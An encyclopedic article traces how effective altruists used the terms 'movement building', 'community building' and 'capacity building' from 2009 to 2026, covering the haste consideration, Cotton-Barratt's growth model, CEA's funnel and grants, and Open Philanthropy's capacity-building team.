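# "Movement building", "community building" and "capacity building" in effective altruism: history and meanings

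## "Movement building": from Giving What We Can to the first outreach plans, 2009–2014

Effective altruism (EA) is the project of finding out how to do the most good with given resources and acting on the findings. The name also covers the people engaged in it. Some of them do direct work, which is work on a problem itself, such as distributing bed nets against malaria or researching AI safety. Others do meta work, which increases the people, money or knowledge available for direct work, for example by recruiting donors, training researchers or running student groups. Effective altruists have called meta work movement building, community building, field building and capacity building, often using more than one name at a time.

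Two ideas have shaped what they recruit people for. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Global catastrophic risks are events that could endanger billions of people, such as engineered pandemics or a disaster caused by advanced AI. Early writers also used "existential risk" or "x-risk" for a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can in 2009. Its members publicly pledge to give 10% of their income, for the rest of their working lives, to the most cost-effective charities in poor countries. It had 233 members and seven international chapters when the magazine Philosophy Now described it in *The Philosophy of Giving*. A second Oxford organisation, 80,000 Hours, began in February 2011 and advises people on careers that do good. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) started as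 an umbrella charity for these two and is now the main organisation supporting the EA community. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of this work, became important later. It is backed by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. By 2025 it had given 80,000 Hours over $20 million, according to the Wikipedia article *80,000 Hours*.

### The vote of December 2011

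The name "Centre for Effective Altruism" came about because Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours needed a name for their joint charity. William MacAskill, who co-founded both Oxford organisations, writes in *The history of the term 'effective altruism'* (2014) that they decided around August 2011 to incorporate together so that they could take on paid staff. The charity's working title was High Impact Alliance. The founders also needed a word for the kind of person they had in mind. The usual term was the tongue-in-cheek "super-hardcore do-gooder", which MacAskill disliked enough to complain about it by email that October.

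The group brainstormed names, and one member sorted the suggestions into three lists: words for the ethical part (altruist, utilitarian, humanist), words for the maximising part (rational, optimal, effective) and words for the organisation itself. The third list contained alliance, group, centre, community, institute, network and association. Nobody seems to have proposed "movement". A shortlist of fifteen names followed, including Rational Altruist Community and Big Visions Network, and the group voted on 5 December 2011. MacAskill listed seventeen voters and thought, but wasn't certain, that the list was complete. CEA won by a clear margin. Matt Wage and Niel Bowerman were among the voters. Wage later wrote the best-known argument for recruiting early, and Bowerman wrote a plan for CEA's outreach.

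The founders intended CEA as a legal entity with no public presence, and MacAskill had thought "effective altruism" too abstract an idea to catch on. Three months after the vote, in *A Name for a Movement?* (2012), Jeff Kaufman, a blogger in the same circles, was still asking readers what to call the "young movement". Smart Giving, Optimal Philanthropy and Efficient Charity were all in use, and Kaufman leaned towards "Smart Giving" or "Effective Giving". In a February 2013 update, Kaufman noted that the "community" seemed to have settled on effective altruism. Kaufman used "movement" and "community" interchangeably in that post, as most people did at the time.

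MacAskill gave another reason the founders wanted a name. The directors of both organisations had come to think that the best thing each of them could do was to encourage other people to use their lives to do good as effectively as possible. He added that this activity is "now usually called 'movement-building'". He was writing in 2014 about 2011, so the phrase is evidence of how people spoke in 2014, but not necessarily in 2011.

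### What people called it at the time

In October 2011, the user spindoctor urged more "consciousness-raising" through campus leaflets, petitions, books and conferences, in a thread called *making a utilitarian charity* on Felicifia, a forum for utilitarians. Spindoctor hoped for a utilitarian movement among students and pointed out that building it would give its members a base for funding charities and lobbying governments. This described the idea of movement building and came close to using the phrase.

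The term "meta-charity" was more widely used. Kaufman's *Metacharities* (June 2012) applied it both to organisations that evaluate charities, such as GiveWell, and to organisations that promote giving more and giving better, such as Giving What We Can. The term was broader than "movement building" because it included research on charities, but it was also narrower because it covered only organisations, not individuals who persuade friends to pledge.

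MacAskill (2012), in *Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours, and Meta-Charity*, used the same word on 15 November when asking readers of LessWrong, a forum about rationality, for donations. He argued that a dollar given to Giving What We Can should move more than a dollar to the best poverty charities. By March 2012 volunteers had put in time worth $170,000, and the organisation had moved $1.7 million to recommended charities and collected pledges of a further $68 million. That is $10 moved and $400 pledged per dollar of time. MacAskill reduced these figures to $8 and $130 to allow for gifts that people would have made anyway, members who would drop out, and donations to less than the best charities.

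About 94% of that discounted return was money that members had promised but not yet given. The estimate therefore depended heavily on how many young people would keep a lifelong promise, which nobody could have known in 2012. MacAskill conceded that meta-charity was new and poorly tested, and that anyone who strongly preferred donations now to donations later might reasonably decline to fund it. Some members of 80,000 Hours planned to take lucrative jobs in order to donate, and one commenter would be surprised if most of them were still doing so in five years.

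Five days later, MacAskill answered donors' questions in business terms in *Responses to questions on donating to 80k, GWWC, EAA and LYCS* (2012). He wrote that 80,000 Hours' priorities were "marketing and recruitment" and that its staff tracked new members per week, income pledged per member, website visitors and the share of members who said they had changed their career plans. By then, Effective Animal Activism and The Life You Can Save had joined CEA's original two organisations.

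Others preferred to speak of a movement. In June 2012 the Effective Altruism Network, a project Mark Lee was working on, announced on Felicifia that it was "building a nationwide movement" of chapters at American colleges. The announcement, *Strategic/Effective Altruism Network* (2012), described a team of twenty who were packaging exercises on philanthropy and career choice so that any bright student could run a session without already knowing the ideas. The team expected to do better than an education reform group that had started 80 chapters in a year with two people.

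The earliest known use of "movement building" by an effective altruist is in a comment by Toby Ord, which Brian Tomasik, an essayist on reducing suffering, reproduced in *The Haste Consideration, Revisited*. Ord wrote that at the start of a movement, "movement building could easily be the most important ...". He was replying to a blog post of 16 April 2012, so the comment dates from then or later. Earlier uses may well exist. Ord did not explain the phrase, which suggests that readers already knew it.

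### The haste consideration

Ord was answering a post on the 80,000 Hours blog that argued directly for recruitment. In that post, *The haste consideration*, Wage (2012) claimed that resources for improving the world are vastly more valuable if you have them sooner.

1. If you spent all your effort on it, you could within two years persuade one person to become an effective altruist who is at least as good as you are at improving the world. Wage thought this true of most people who went about it strategically.
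2. That person would otherwise have done nothing altruistic.
3. Now compare two lives. The late starter does nothing altruistic for two years and then improves the world as much as possible until the end. The recruiter spends the two years finding one such person and then stops, and the recruit carries on instead.
4. Since the recruit is at least as effective as you, the recruiter's life does at least as much good as the late starter's.
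5. So two years of recruiting now are worth at least as much as everything you could do afterwards, and they are worth more than any two-year stretch later on.

People objected that the late starter might go on to recruit ten others, which would surely be better than recruiting one person. Wage replied that the recruit is by stipulation at least as good as you, and so will do something at least as valuable as recruiting ten people. The reply is valid, but it relies on a strong premise, because the person you find in two years must match you as a recruiter as well as a donor or researcher. Wage concluded that if a career path requires several years of study with no altruistic activity, those years are a major drawback.

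Tomasik restated the argument as a rate of return. If it takes N years to create another person like yourself, the yearly return r satisfies (1 + r)^N = 2. With N = 2, r is √2 − 1, or about 41% a year, far more than any ordinary investment returns. If each recruit then recruits at the same pace, one person becomes two after two years, four after four years, and 32 after ten. If the first person waits two years before starting, there are only 16 after ten years, and the movement stays half as large as it would have been for as long as the doubling continues.

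Tomasik objected that the doubling cannot continue, because growth that looks exponential at first usually flattens into an S-shaped, or logistic, curve. He illustrated this with a series that begins 1, 2, 4, 7, 14, rises to 50 and stays there until it ends after 23 periods. Someone who sees only the first five periods would see a return of almost 100% each time. But skipping the opening 1, so that everything happens one period sooner, raises the sum of the whole series only from 884 to 933, a gain of 5.5%.

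The same holds for Wage's recruits. If only 1,000 people could ever be won over, a movement that doubles every two years reaches that ceiling in about year 20, and one that starts two years later reaches it in about year 22. From then on they are the same size. Over a century, the earlier start yields roughly 2,000 extra person-years out of about 83,000, an advantage of about 2.5%, compared with 100% in the unlimited model.

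Wage's second premise is weaker if the pool of receptive people is finite and others are recruiting from it too. In that case, the person you persuade this year is probably someone the movement would have reached a few years later. Gaining those few years has some value, but Wage credits you with a lifetime.

Tomasik also asked whether the same reasoning would have seemed sane in the past. If a movement grows at 50% a year, the reasoning implies that a year of work in 1975 was worth 58 times as much as one in 1985 and about 190,000 times as much as one in 2005. He found that hard to believe, except perhaps for a founder like the philosopher Peter Singer, and he presumed that even without Singer the modern animal-rights movement would have emerged in some form. He also thought the logistic curve was too optimistic, since most past movements have shrunk or vanished.

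He made one large exception, for the case where artificial general intelligence arrives and locks in whatever values are influential at the time. The size of a movement on that date would then matter more than its size summed over all time. A two-year head start could nearly double the support available if the date falls while growth is still steep, but would make little difference once growth has levelled off. He weighed the case for haste against the value of further learning. After years of study, his own estimates of what works still changed by factors of 3, 10 or even 100, and sometimes changed sign.

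In his comment, Ord accepted part of this criticism. He agreed that the argument for haste, as distinct from the general case for growth, depends on how quickly recruiting gets harder. But he denied that the approach was a pyramid scheme, because nobody at the top benefits privately from those below. He compared it to Google, whose founders were right to spend some of their time hiring programmers, and then hiring people to do the hiring. He added that recruiting only for the sake of more recruiting would produce little lasting growth. He said people join an organisation that visibly does something, and guessed that perhaps half its time should go to direct, or "first order", work.

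Nine years after Wage's post, Ryan Carey's *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong* reported that nobody in the movement seemed to believe the argument any more. Carey estimated that the movement grew by over 50% a year around 2010, which made Wage's assumption of 41% plausible at the time, but by only about 10% a year in 2018–2020. These rates imply that the doubling time rose from under two years to more than seven. Carey read the slowdown as the levelling-off that Tomasik had predicted. That is the natural reading, though growth would also have slowed if effective altruists had put less effort into recruiting.

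Carey had noticed the same thing in his own recruiting. His best friends were easier to recruit than his other friends, and recruiting became harder still after university. His early recruits, from high school and the local LessWrong group, seemed to matter far more than the later ones. He suggested that some students should spend about one full-time month on recruiting, and others about a year.

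Carey's remaining complaint was that recruits do not change their minds when their recruiters do. A commenter, AGB, replied with an example in which recruiting still does better than expected. In 2015 you spend a year recruiting and expect two years of work on cause P in return. By 2020 you have decided that cause Q is ten times better, but only a quarter of your recruits follow you there. You get six months of work on Q, which is worth five years on P, more than the two you expected. Carey edited the post to grant that the complaint did not count against haste as such. The discussion then turned to a more awkward point, that recruits in practice update only a little and that recruiters harden their own views by repeating them.

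### CEA's outreach project

By then the phrase had spread well beyond comment threads and become vague. A LessWrong post, *Effective Effective Altruism Fundraising and Movement-Building*, warned that a movement too keen on its own growth would rightly arouse suspicion and might end up good only at promoting itself. One commenter wanted to drop the term because it could cover founding GiveWell, giving TED talks, running a camp at Burning Man and pledging 10% of one's income. The commenter preferred to judge each activity by what it achieved.

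CEA gave "movement building" a more definite meaning in 2014. Bowerman, its Director of Special Projects, planned to spend the next couple of years working with MacAskill on EA Outreach, a project to "grow and strengthen" the EA movement. *Effective altruism outreach plans* (Bowerman, 2014), published on 2 May, set out a "movement-building strategy" with four stages that a person was supposed to pass through.

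| Stage | What happens to the person | What CEA planned |
|---|---|---|
| Initial contact | Hears about EA and wants to find out more | A media campaign and speaking tour around MacAskill's book, due in summer 2015 |
| Getting involved | Learns the principles, joins the community and starts to act | A website, EffectiveAltruism.org, as the entry point to the many EA organisations |
| Training up | Gains the information, mentors, networks and resources to have more impact | Relatively little, since 80,000 Hours and the Center for Applied Rationality already did this; possibly a mentoring scheme |
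| Sustainability | Stays involved without burning out | Care for the movement's survival and for its public image |

The framework built on a model used in Barack Obama's first presidential campaign, where Bowerman had volunteered on the energy and environment policy team. He had developed it further with colleagues while setting up the UK Youth Climate Coalition. When a reader asked whether it derived from a psychological theory of behaviour change, Bowerman said it did not. So the strategy used "movement" in the campaigner's sense, which involves recruiting and retaining volunteers.

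Unlike a campaign, EA had no election day, and under "sustainability" Bowerman worried about what the movement might become. The public might come to see it as too weird (for example, if it focused solely on existential risk from AI) or too mainstream (if giving 1% to Oxfam counted as effective altruism), or one cause might dominate it. He also named two audiences: people much like those already involved, and "VIPs", because a surprisingly small number of influential people had been behind most of CEA's successes so far. The plan had given no figure for success, and another reader asked whether CEA would measure it by book sales, email sign-ups or attendance at meet-ups. The following year, Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *How valuable is movement growth?*, tried to make such comparisons more rigorous with a model of people's awareness of a movement and their inclination towards it.

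The other names were already in use. 80,000 Hours wrote of "building capacity" in the same year, and "community building" appears in CEA's first advertisement for the outreach team, *Career opportunities in effective altruism outreach* (Bowerman, 2014), posted on 21 February. The project aimed to increase the number of people who call themselves effective altruists, to make them more engaged and better able to work together, and to keep the movement from collapsing or stagnating. CEA offered salaries between £18,000 and £40,000 and wanted people who could combine at least two of five skills: community building, secretarial work, marketing, writing and web development.

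## "Community building" and "building effective altruism", 2015–2026

CEA's 2014 outreach plan had four stages, beginning with a media campaign and a speaking tour. A year later, Cotton-Barratt's model of movement growth gave CEA a reason to be more careful with publicity. By 2018, CEA was putting more of its effort into strengthening groups and individuals, and it used the term "community building" for its grants and in its strategy documents.

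### Awareness and inclination

Cotton-Barratt described each person by their awareness, which is how much they know about the movement, and their inclination, which is how favourably they feel about it or would feel if they knew more. People who are high in both make up the movement, while those with high awareness and low inclination are its opponents. Publicity, such as a widely reported stunt, mainly raises awareness, though a stunt that offends people also lowers inclination. Advocacy, such as a persuasive newspaper article, reaches fewer people but improves their inclination.

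Whether such a stunt is worthwhile depends on whether the movement's final size is already settled. If it is, outreach can only bring that size forward, and the gain is:

extra work = (eventual size − current size) × time gained

If a movement of 10,000 people is growing by 10 a day towards 100,000, ten extra recruits bring its growth forward by one day. This yields 90,000 person-days of work, or about 250 person-years, so each recruit is worth about 25 years of direct work. If the movement will only reach 20,000, the figure drops to 2.5 years. In cases like these, publicity is usually better than advocacy because it is faster.

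Cotton-Barratt thought EA was more likely to end in controversy, where almost everyone knows about the movement and its size depends on what they think of it. Suppose the same movement is heading for a million members, and a stunt brings in 300 people but puts off 1% of everyone who might have joined. The stunt gains a month of growth, which adds roughly 80,000 person-years, but it also leaves the movement 10,000 people smaller, which loses 200,000 person-years over twenty years at full size.

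Small changes in attitude can matter this much because committed supporters come from the far end of the distribution. If a billion people's attitudes follow a normal curve, 72,000 of them are at least 3.8 standard deviations more favourable than average. Lowering the threshold to 3.7 adds another 35,000.

Cotton-Barratt also roughly estimated that bringing one person into the movement was worth about $300,000 of direct work, and that noticeably improving one person's opinion of it was worth about $150,000. Cotton-Barratt said these numbers were "basically pulled out of my head", but would have been mildly surprised if they were wrong by much more than a factor of ten. An error of that size could easily reverse the ranking, so the case for advocacy depends more on the controversy scenario than on these estimates. Cotton-Barratt advised avoiding hostility and moralising, winning over good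 communicators early, and doing direct work, partly because it shows that the movement is sincere.

In 2015 the argument for a good reputation was that it would eventually produce a bigger movement. In a foreword added in November 2017, Cotton-Barratt questioned whether a bigger movement was better. Larger movements spend more effort on communication and coordination, so doubling the size might add much less than double the value. For some problems the best community might be quite small, with as many as possible of the people best placed to contribute and few others.

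### Fidelity

People can also become well disposed towards something that only resembles effective altruism. In *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, Vaughan (2017) compared ways of communicating by how much of an idea's nuance survives. Vaughan likened the problem to the telephone game, in which children whisper a message along a line and it comes out garbled. One idea that lost nuance was earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate. It reached newspaper readers under headlines like "Join Wall Street. Save the world."

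A high-fidelity method can convey many ideas, treat them in depth, reach people in a setting where they might change their minds, and let the speaker learn from their reactions. A long private conversation does well on all four counts, while a heated political argument on Twitter fails on all four.

CEA's *Models of Community Building* recommended moving away from the mass media and towards local groups, in-person meetings and detailed research articles. CEA also adjusted Cotton-Barratt's advice. Because it had found inclination harder to change than awareness, it concentrated on giving more information to people who were already sympathetic. Choosing the audience therefore became a larger part of the work than persuading the public.

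In *Why we're getting the fidelity model wrong*, a campaigner with more than six years' experience of social media objected to how people applied the model. The campaigner agreed that books and conversations should be the backbone of EA's communications, but argued that if EA organisations stay off social media, the discussion goes on without them and newcomers first meet a distorted version of EA from someone else. Both the campaigner and Vaughan can be right, because Vaughan ranked channels against each other, while the campaigner compared using a poor channel with saying nothing. In 2025 the Centre for Effective Altruism conceded much of the campaigner's argument, writing that by failing to defend itself it had "let critics define us".

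### Community Building Grants

On 22 February 2018, CEA announced larger-scale funding for community building. *Announcing Effective Altruism Community Building Grants* (2018) offered individuals and groups between $5,000 and $100,000, mainly so that volunteer-run local groups could have full-time, paid organisers. The default grant for a full-time organiser was $35,000 for a year's living costs and $10,000 for the group's expenses. Earlier support had mostly helped start groups or given many groups a little help. CEA now wanted to strengthen a few, because it believed that some of the larger, established groups produced far more value than the average one.

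CEA had considered similar plans before and dropped them. The community had been too small for most groups to attract enough regulars, and the best organisers could have done other valuable work instead. A funded group also tends to keep people from starting a better one in the same city. By 2018 the community had grown, some groups had impressed CEA, and money was easier to find than talented people. CEA hoped the grants would "turn money into talent".

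CEA looked for communities that were "strong (rather than simply large)" and planned to judge them by how deeply their core members were engaged. Earlier assessments had counted members or attendance. CEA assessed organisers by asking whether it would be excited to have ten or a hundred more people like them. The first round drew over 30 applications, most of them for full-time work, according to *CEA update, April 2018* (2018).

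Giving What We Can's *Community building for effective altruism* cites one of the results CEA reported in 2020. After a grant, the team running the Stanford group grew to 13 people, its introductory course attracted 195 participants, and 250 people applied for 20 places on a research fellowship. CEA noted that the grants were not the only cause. Most of these figures measure size, although the aim in the announcement was to move away from such measures.

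### The funnel and the three factors

CEA published its models of the community in April and May 2018. Two of them use the same six levels of engagement. *The Concentric Circles model* defines the levels, and *The funnel model* treats them as a path, an idea taken from the sales funnel that businesses use to turn passers-by into repeat customers. CEA matched its projects to the steps along this path.

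| Level | Who is in it | CEA projects that helped people reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | People who might like EA but have not engaged with it | None |
| Followers | Have spent a couple of hours on the ideas and find them plausible | Newsletter, local groups |
| Participants | Have spent a couple of days and want to act | Local groups, Giving What We Can, EAGx (regional conferences) |
| Contributors | Have spent weeks or months and would make significant sacrifices | EA Global (the main conferences), internships |
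| Core | Have committed their careers and most of their resources | Grants to individuals, outreach to individuals |
| Leadership | Lead major EA organisations or the development of EA ideas | None listed |

The 2014 plan had also led people through stages, but in 2018 CEA concentrated on the step from contributor to core. It thought many contributors were willing to work full-time on the most pressing problems and lacked only skills and contacts. It did not focus on helping people who had just heard of EA.

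The three-factor model explains why a small number of people might deserve so much attention. It treats a person's impact as a product:

impact = resources × dedication × realization

Dedication is the share of their resources that people devote to helping others, and realization is roughly how much good those resources do. Suppose one person has $50,000 a year and gives 1% to a charity that does one unit of good per $1,000, for a total of 0.5 units. Another has $500,000 a year and gives 10% to a charity that is ten times as effective, for a total of 500 units. The second person's resources, dedication and realization are each ten times as high, so they do a thousand times as much good. In a group of this donor and 999 people like the first, that donor would account for about half of the total good.

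The formula supports helping existing members as well as selective recruiting. If the first donor moves to the better charity, their impact rises tenfold. Recruiting nine more donors like the first, the approach implied by the 2014 sense of "movement building", would produce the same gain.

CEA warned against concluding from this that the most engaged people are the most valuable. Its example was Bill Gates, who had probably done more good than nearly everyone in the EA community but was not part of its core. CEA still expected engagement to correlate with dedication and realization. Agarwalla and Khandelwal criticised the funnel for defining its segments by what people contribute to the movement's goals, and compared it to headlights that leave much else in the dark.

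### From "promoting" to "building"

A third label came into use alongside these two. In August 2014, 80,000 Hours published a page called *Promoting effective altruism*, although its archive also lists an update under that title from November 2013. The page defined the work as expanding the capabilities of people who try to do good using evidence and without favouring a particular cause. A longer profile, now called *Building effective altruism*, later replaced it.

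The 80,000 Hours archive dates the profile to March 2017, with an update in July 2020. A reading list on the EA Forum, the movement's main online discussion site, dates it to March 2018, but the publisher's own record is better evidence. The archive lists pages under their current titles, so the profile may not have had its current title in March 2017. The original title probably used the word "promoting", which still appears in the page's address, in most of its text, and in the notice on the old page that directs readers to it.

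The 80,000 Hours profile covers both spreading the ideas and "growing the community of people who take these ideas seriously". 80,000 Hours put the combined 2019 budgets of organisations doing such work at about $25 million, nearly half of it GiveWell's, but acknowledged that this total was too high because the organisations also did research and other work. It favoured quality of outreach over speed of growth because EA's credibility would suffer if the movement aggressively promoted its current recommendations and later research found them misguided.

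The EA Forum similarly renamed its topic page on movement building "Building effective altruism". The Forum defines the term as work on "growing, shaping, or otherwise improving effective altruism" as a community of thought and practice. That definition includes work that adds no members, such as improving discussion or coordination.

The page's revision log on the EA Forum starts on 14 May 2021 and does not show when the title changed. No editor gave a reason for the change. In October 2023 an editor replaced "movement building" with "building effective altruism" in the sentence that introduces the examples. The page still uses "EA movement-building work" and "effective altruism community building". Whittlestone also called the work "capacity-building" in a 2017 profile for CEA, *Building an Effective Altruism Community*.

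### FTX and the return of growth

The community kept growing quickly after the turn to quality. In November 2021 CEA's groups team reported that many of its figures had risen by 100% to 400% in a year, and a month later another EA Forum post recommended "movement building at top universities". CEA's spending rose from $6.9 million in 2021 to $25.1 million in 2023, while its staff grew only from 24 to 34. Part of the community's growth came from the money and fame of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose crypto exchange, FTX, collapsed in late 2022.

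According to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), EA then spent more than two years in a "defensive crouch". In 2024 CEA deliberately made growth a lower priority while it cut spending by 24% and hired more than 20 people. Its provisional data suggested that the community had shrunk since the FTX peak but was larger in 2025 than in 2021.

CEA's strategy for 2025 and 2026 reversed that priority. Its central word was "stewardship", by which CEA meant taking more responsibility for the community as a whole by setting common goals, coordinating, and providing things that benefit everyone but that no single group would pay for. CEA distinguished this from owning the community. The main priority was growth, supported by work on EA's public image, on finding more funders and on CEA itself. CEA reasoned that more members would do more good through their careers and donations, and that growth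 would show that EA was recovering.

Some members thought growth was the wrong target for a community in poor health. One commenter, Neel, argued that if FTX had done much of the damage, CEA should focus on improving governance, rebuilding trust and explaining what had gone wrong. Newcomers who know little about EA can also lower the morale of long-standing members, and some people might see the emphasis on growth as a refusal to acknowledge past failures.

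Jessica McCurdy, who leads CEA's growth work, replied that CEA was aiming for moderate rather than maximum growth, and that she counted keeping existing members and helping them progress as part of growth. She also pointed to a published set of lessons from Effective Ventures, CEA's parent organisation, but granted that it might not be enough. Neel was largely satisfied when a colleague of hers described the aim as "building sustainable momentum". Much of the disagreement had been about the word "growth", but how much effort should go into governance remained unresolved.

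Another commenter saw a tension between growth and CEA's "principles-first" approach, which builds the community around EA's general principles instead of one cause such as AI. Fewer people share the principles than care about one of the causes, and a community that grows fast has less time to teach those principles. McCurdy cited a study at New York University, which suggested that over five times as many students were sympathetic to EA as were both sympathetic and familiar with it. The study answers the worry that too few people share the principles, but not the worry about how fast a community can absorb newcomers. McCurdy also told group organisers to keep advertising widely at the start of term and then concentrating on the few people who take the ideas most seriously.

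A third critic, writing as AnonymousEAForumAccount, wanted more growth but doubted CEA's claim that growth had "long been at the core" of its mission. The critic wrote that organisations with growth at their core publish their growth rates, and that members had been asking CEA for such figures for nearly a decade. CEA replied that a dashboard for the whole movement would take a lot of work, and that it was concentrating on its own targets first.

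### The 2025 results and the future of the grants

CEA reported in February 2026 that its programmes had grown by 20–25% at each level of engagement, exceeding its target of 7.5–10% (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026, *CEA is growing again*).

| Level of engagement | Typical evidence | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring EA | Viewing three or more pages of EffectiveAltruism.org | 47,000 | 58,000 |
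| Actively involved | Attending an EAGx conference or finishing an online course | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Committing to impact | Attending EA Global | 3,900 | 4,900 |
| Actualizing impact | Holding a high-impact job after contact with CEA's programmes | about 2,250 | about 2,700 |

These figures count people who used CEA's programmes, so they are only indirect evidence of EA's size. The number of website visitors alone rose by about 9,200, which could account for most of the increase at the lowest level, while the number of people logging in to the EA Forum rose by 1%. The figures for jobs are closer to what CEA cares about, but Li and colleagues did not claim that CEA had caused the career changes. They judged that these figures mostly showed the effect of programmes from 2023 and 2024, before the growth strategy began.

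The results count against the fear that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) would grow by lowering its standards or spending much more. Attendance at EA Global rose by 28% with the same admissions bar, and CEA's spending on comparable activities rose by only 0.4%. For 2026, CEA set a goal of 10–15% growth, lower than it had just achieved, because it wanted to spend the year preparing for much faster growth from 2027.

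The growth figures exclude Community Building Grants, and the new strategy changed who runs them. Naomi N (2026) announced in *Transitioning the Community Building Grants Program* on 26 March that EA Funds would take over evaluating grants later in the year. EA Funds, a grantmaker, had merged with CEA in July 2025, so the grants stay within the same organisation. CEA also wound down or handed over most of its other support for organisers, including regular check-ins, a retreat and a shared online workspace.

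In 2018 CEA called the grants a promising and "scalable" way to turn funding into talent. In 2026 it concluded that the programme did not scale in the way its strategy required. The best groups worked in different ways, so nobody could derive a model for others to copy, and each group's success depended heavily on its leader. CEA also judged that most of the programme's impact came from the money. It expected the loss of support to make good organisers somewhat harder to recruit and keep, and some of them had asked for more guidance. Existing groups can still receive funding, but the programme remains closed to new applicants, who can apply to the EA Infrastructure Fund instead. The grants may also be renamed once the transfer is complete.

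## "Capacity building": Open Philanthropy's term and what it covers

Open Philanthropy gave the name "capacity building" to a grantmaking team in 2023, but effective altruists had used the phrase for years. 80,000 Hours distinguished in 2014 between research into which problems matter most and promoting effective altruism, which it described as "building capacity to act on this research". It called promotion a flexible multiplier because the people and money attracted could go to whichever cause turned out to be best. It reported that each dollar invested in GiveWell and Giving What We Can had moved more than seven dollars to high-priority work. It also warned that methods that had worked might stop working, and that it had an interest in ranking its own work highly.

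Whittlestone emphasized this flexibility more in the 2017 profile for CEA, *Building an Effective Altruism Community*, arguing that investing in the community stays valuable even if effective altruists change their minds about the best causes, because it enlarges the pool of people who can work on new ones.

### Whether recruits would switch causes

The argument holds only if recruits can and will switch. Let p be the chance that priorities change, and s the share of recruits who would follow. The expected share of recruits working on the right cause is then:

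(1 − p) + p × s

If there is an even chance of a change, the share is 100% if everyone follows, 62.5% if a quarter follow (as in AGB's example about the haste consideration), and 50% if nobody follows. The last figure is no better than recruiting specialists for today's favourite cause.

A researcher with ten years' training in biosecurity cannot move into AI research as quickly as a donor can redirect money. Whittlestone granted that such a researcher might do best to stay in biosecurity, and that anyone confident about one cause has much less reason to value flexibility. Working on concrete problems might be the better way to build capacity, if the skills transfer.

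Whittlestone also thought that capacity building could help people who disagree to cooperate. For example, Alice cares most about poverty and Bob about animals, and each has $100 to give. Both think that a dollar spent on the EA community helps their own cause 60% as much as a dollar given directly. If they both give directly, each cause gets $100. If they both give to the community, each cause gets the equivalent of $120 in direct donations. Both causes gain at any figure above 50%, but the arrangement fails if the community sends nearly all its recruits to a third cause.

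### One team under several names

Whittlestone called the work neglected because organisations building the EA community had a combined budget of about $8 million in 2016. Within five years, one team at Open Philanthropy was spending several times that. Claire Zabel took over this area in early 2019 from Nick Beckstead, who had run it part-time. In *Update from Open Philanthropy’s Longtermist EA Movement-Building team*, Zabel (2022) explained that the team tried to increase the number of people who could make progress on longtermist problems, and to support them, while Open Philanthropy's other longtermist programmes tried to make progress on those problems directly.

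The team's formal name was Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism), so Open Philanthropy was using both "movement building" and "community growth" for the same four people and grants.

| Name | Stated aim | Giving |
|---|---|---|
| Longtermist EA Movement-Building, formally Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism) | More people well placed to work on longtermist priorities | About $17 million in 2019, $26 million in 2020 and $60 million in 2021 |
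| Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, by autumn 2023 | More people who aim to prevent catastrophes, and help for them in doing so | Over $440 million in total, including grants under the earlier names |
| The capacity-building team at Coefficient Giving, from November 2025 | More talent aimed at preventing global catastrophes, now mostly from AI | Over $150 million in 2025 |

The team's grants tripled from 2021 to 2022 and then fell to about twice the 2021 level in 2023. Zabel thought the sums were a poor guide to impact, because the best tenth of the grants probably did at least ten times as much good per dollar as the worst tenth.

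By 2022 Zabel considered skilled people's time scarcer than money, so the team spent less effort on vetting proposals and more on creating programmes that people could apply to. Scholarships change fewer careers per dollar than career advice from 80,000 Hours, which uses a lot of skilled labour, but they may change more per hour of a grantmaker's time. She listed five kinds of project that might absorb tens of millions of dollars more: outreach for AI safety, books and videos, training in reasoning, work outside the English-speaking West, and advertising.

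Open Philanthropy described the renamed team's aim in terms of people who want to prevent catastrophes, with a special focus on biosecurity and advanced AI, and did not mention effective altruism or longtermism. Zabel continued to run the team until early 2024, when Open Philanthropy (2024) announced that Eli Rose, who had joined in 2020, would lead it for the time being.

### Reasons for the 2023 name

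Open Philanthropy's team page gives the old name but no reason for dropping it. The closest thing to an explanation is an exchange on the EA Forum that November. In *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, Barnes (2023) listed the renaming among several signs that EA organisations were moving from "longtermism" to "global catastrophic risks", and guessed that public relations worries explained almost all of these changes.

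Zabel replied that, for her, the change of emphasis was mostly not about public relations. She had drafted her case for it in summer 2022, before FTX collapsed. She had noticed that many people doing outreach cared mainly about catastrophic risks or AI, and talked about EA and longtermism largely because they always had. Her preference for the newer term grew stronger as she came to expect advanced AI sooner. Her reply explains the term "global catastrophic risks", but nobody in the exchange discussed the change from "community growth" to "capacity building".

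Others defended the broader wording. Vanessa, who works on technical AI safety and is not a longtermist, thought it would attract more people like herself. Michael Townsend, a researcher at Giving What We Can, said his organisation had adopted similar language because donors may want to prevent catastrophes for the sake of future generations or people alive today.

Barnes thought the broader wording hid real differences. To a longtermist, a disaster that kills 99% of people is far less bad than one that kills everyone, if the survivors recover, but "global catastrophic risk" covers both. Barnes also doubted that people recruited to prevent catastrophes would move to another cause if the case for their work failed, because nobody would have taught them to compare causes impartially. This would lower s in the formula above. Zabel accepted that recruits who share EA's values are more useful,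 other things being equal, since priorities may change. The welfare of digital minds, for instance, might one day seem more important than keeping AI under control. She still favoured moving a moderate share of outreach away from EA for a few years, while keeping the EA route open.

Barnes's last worry was that it is dishonest to recruit people for one reason when you want them for another. Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, had made a broader charge of dishonesty in April. In *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (2023), she argued that EA had always presented itself to the public as concerned with global poverty, and to its committed members as concerned with AI and existential risk. She had observed EA's online spaces for four years without taking part, and based the paper on 4,836 public texts.

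One of her examples is cause-neutrality, which was part of the early case for capacity building. 80,000 Hours had defined capacity building as helping people who do good in a "cause-neutral" way. Gleiberman found that in material for newcomers, cause-neutrality means giving to fight malaria instead of supporting the local animal shelter. Among committed members, it means accepting that poverty is probably not the best cause either, and that reducing existential risk has a higher expected value. If she is right, the capacity was less flexible than 80,000 Hours suggested, because the people building it already had a cause in mind.

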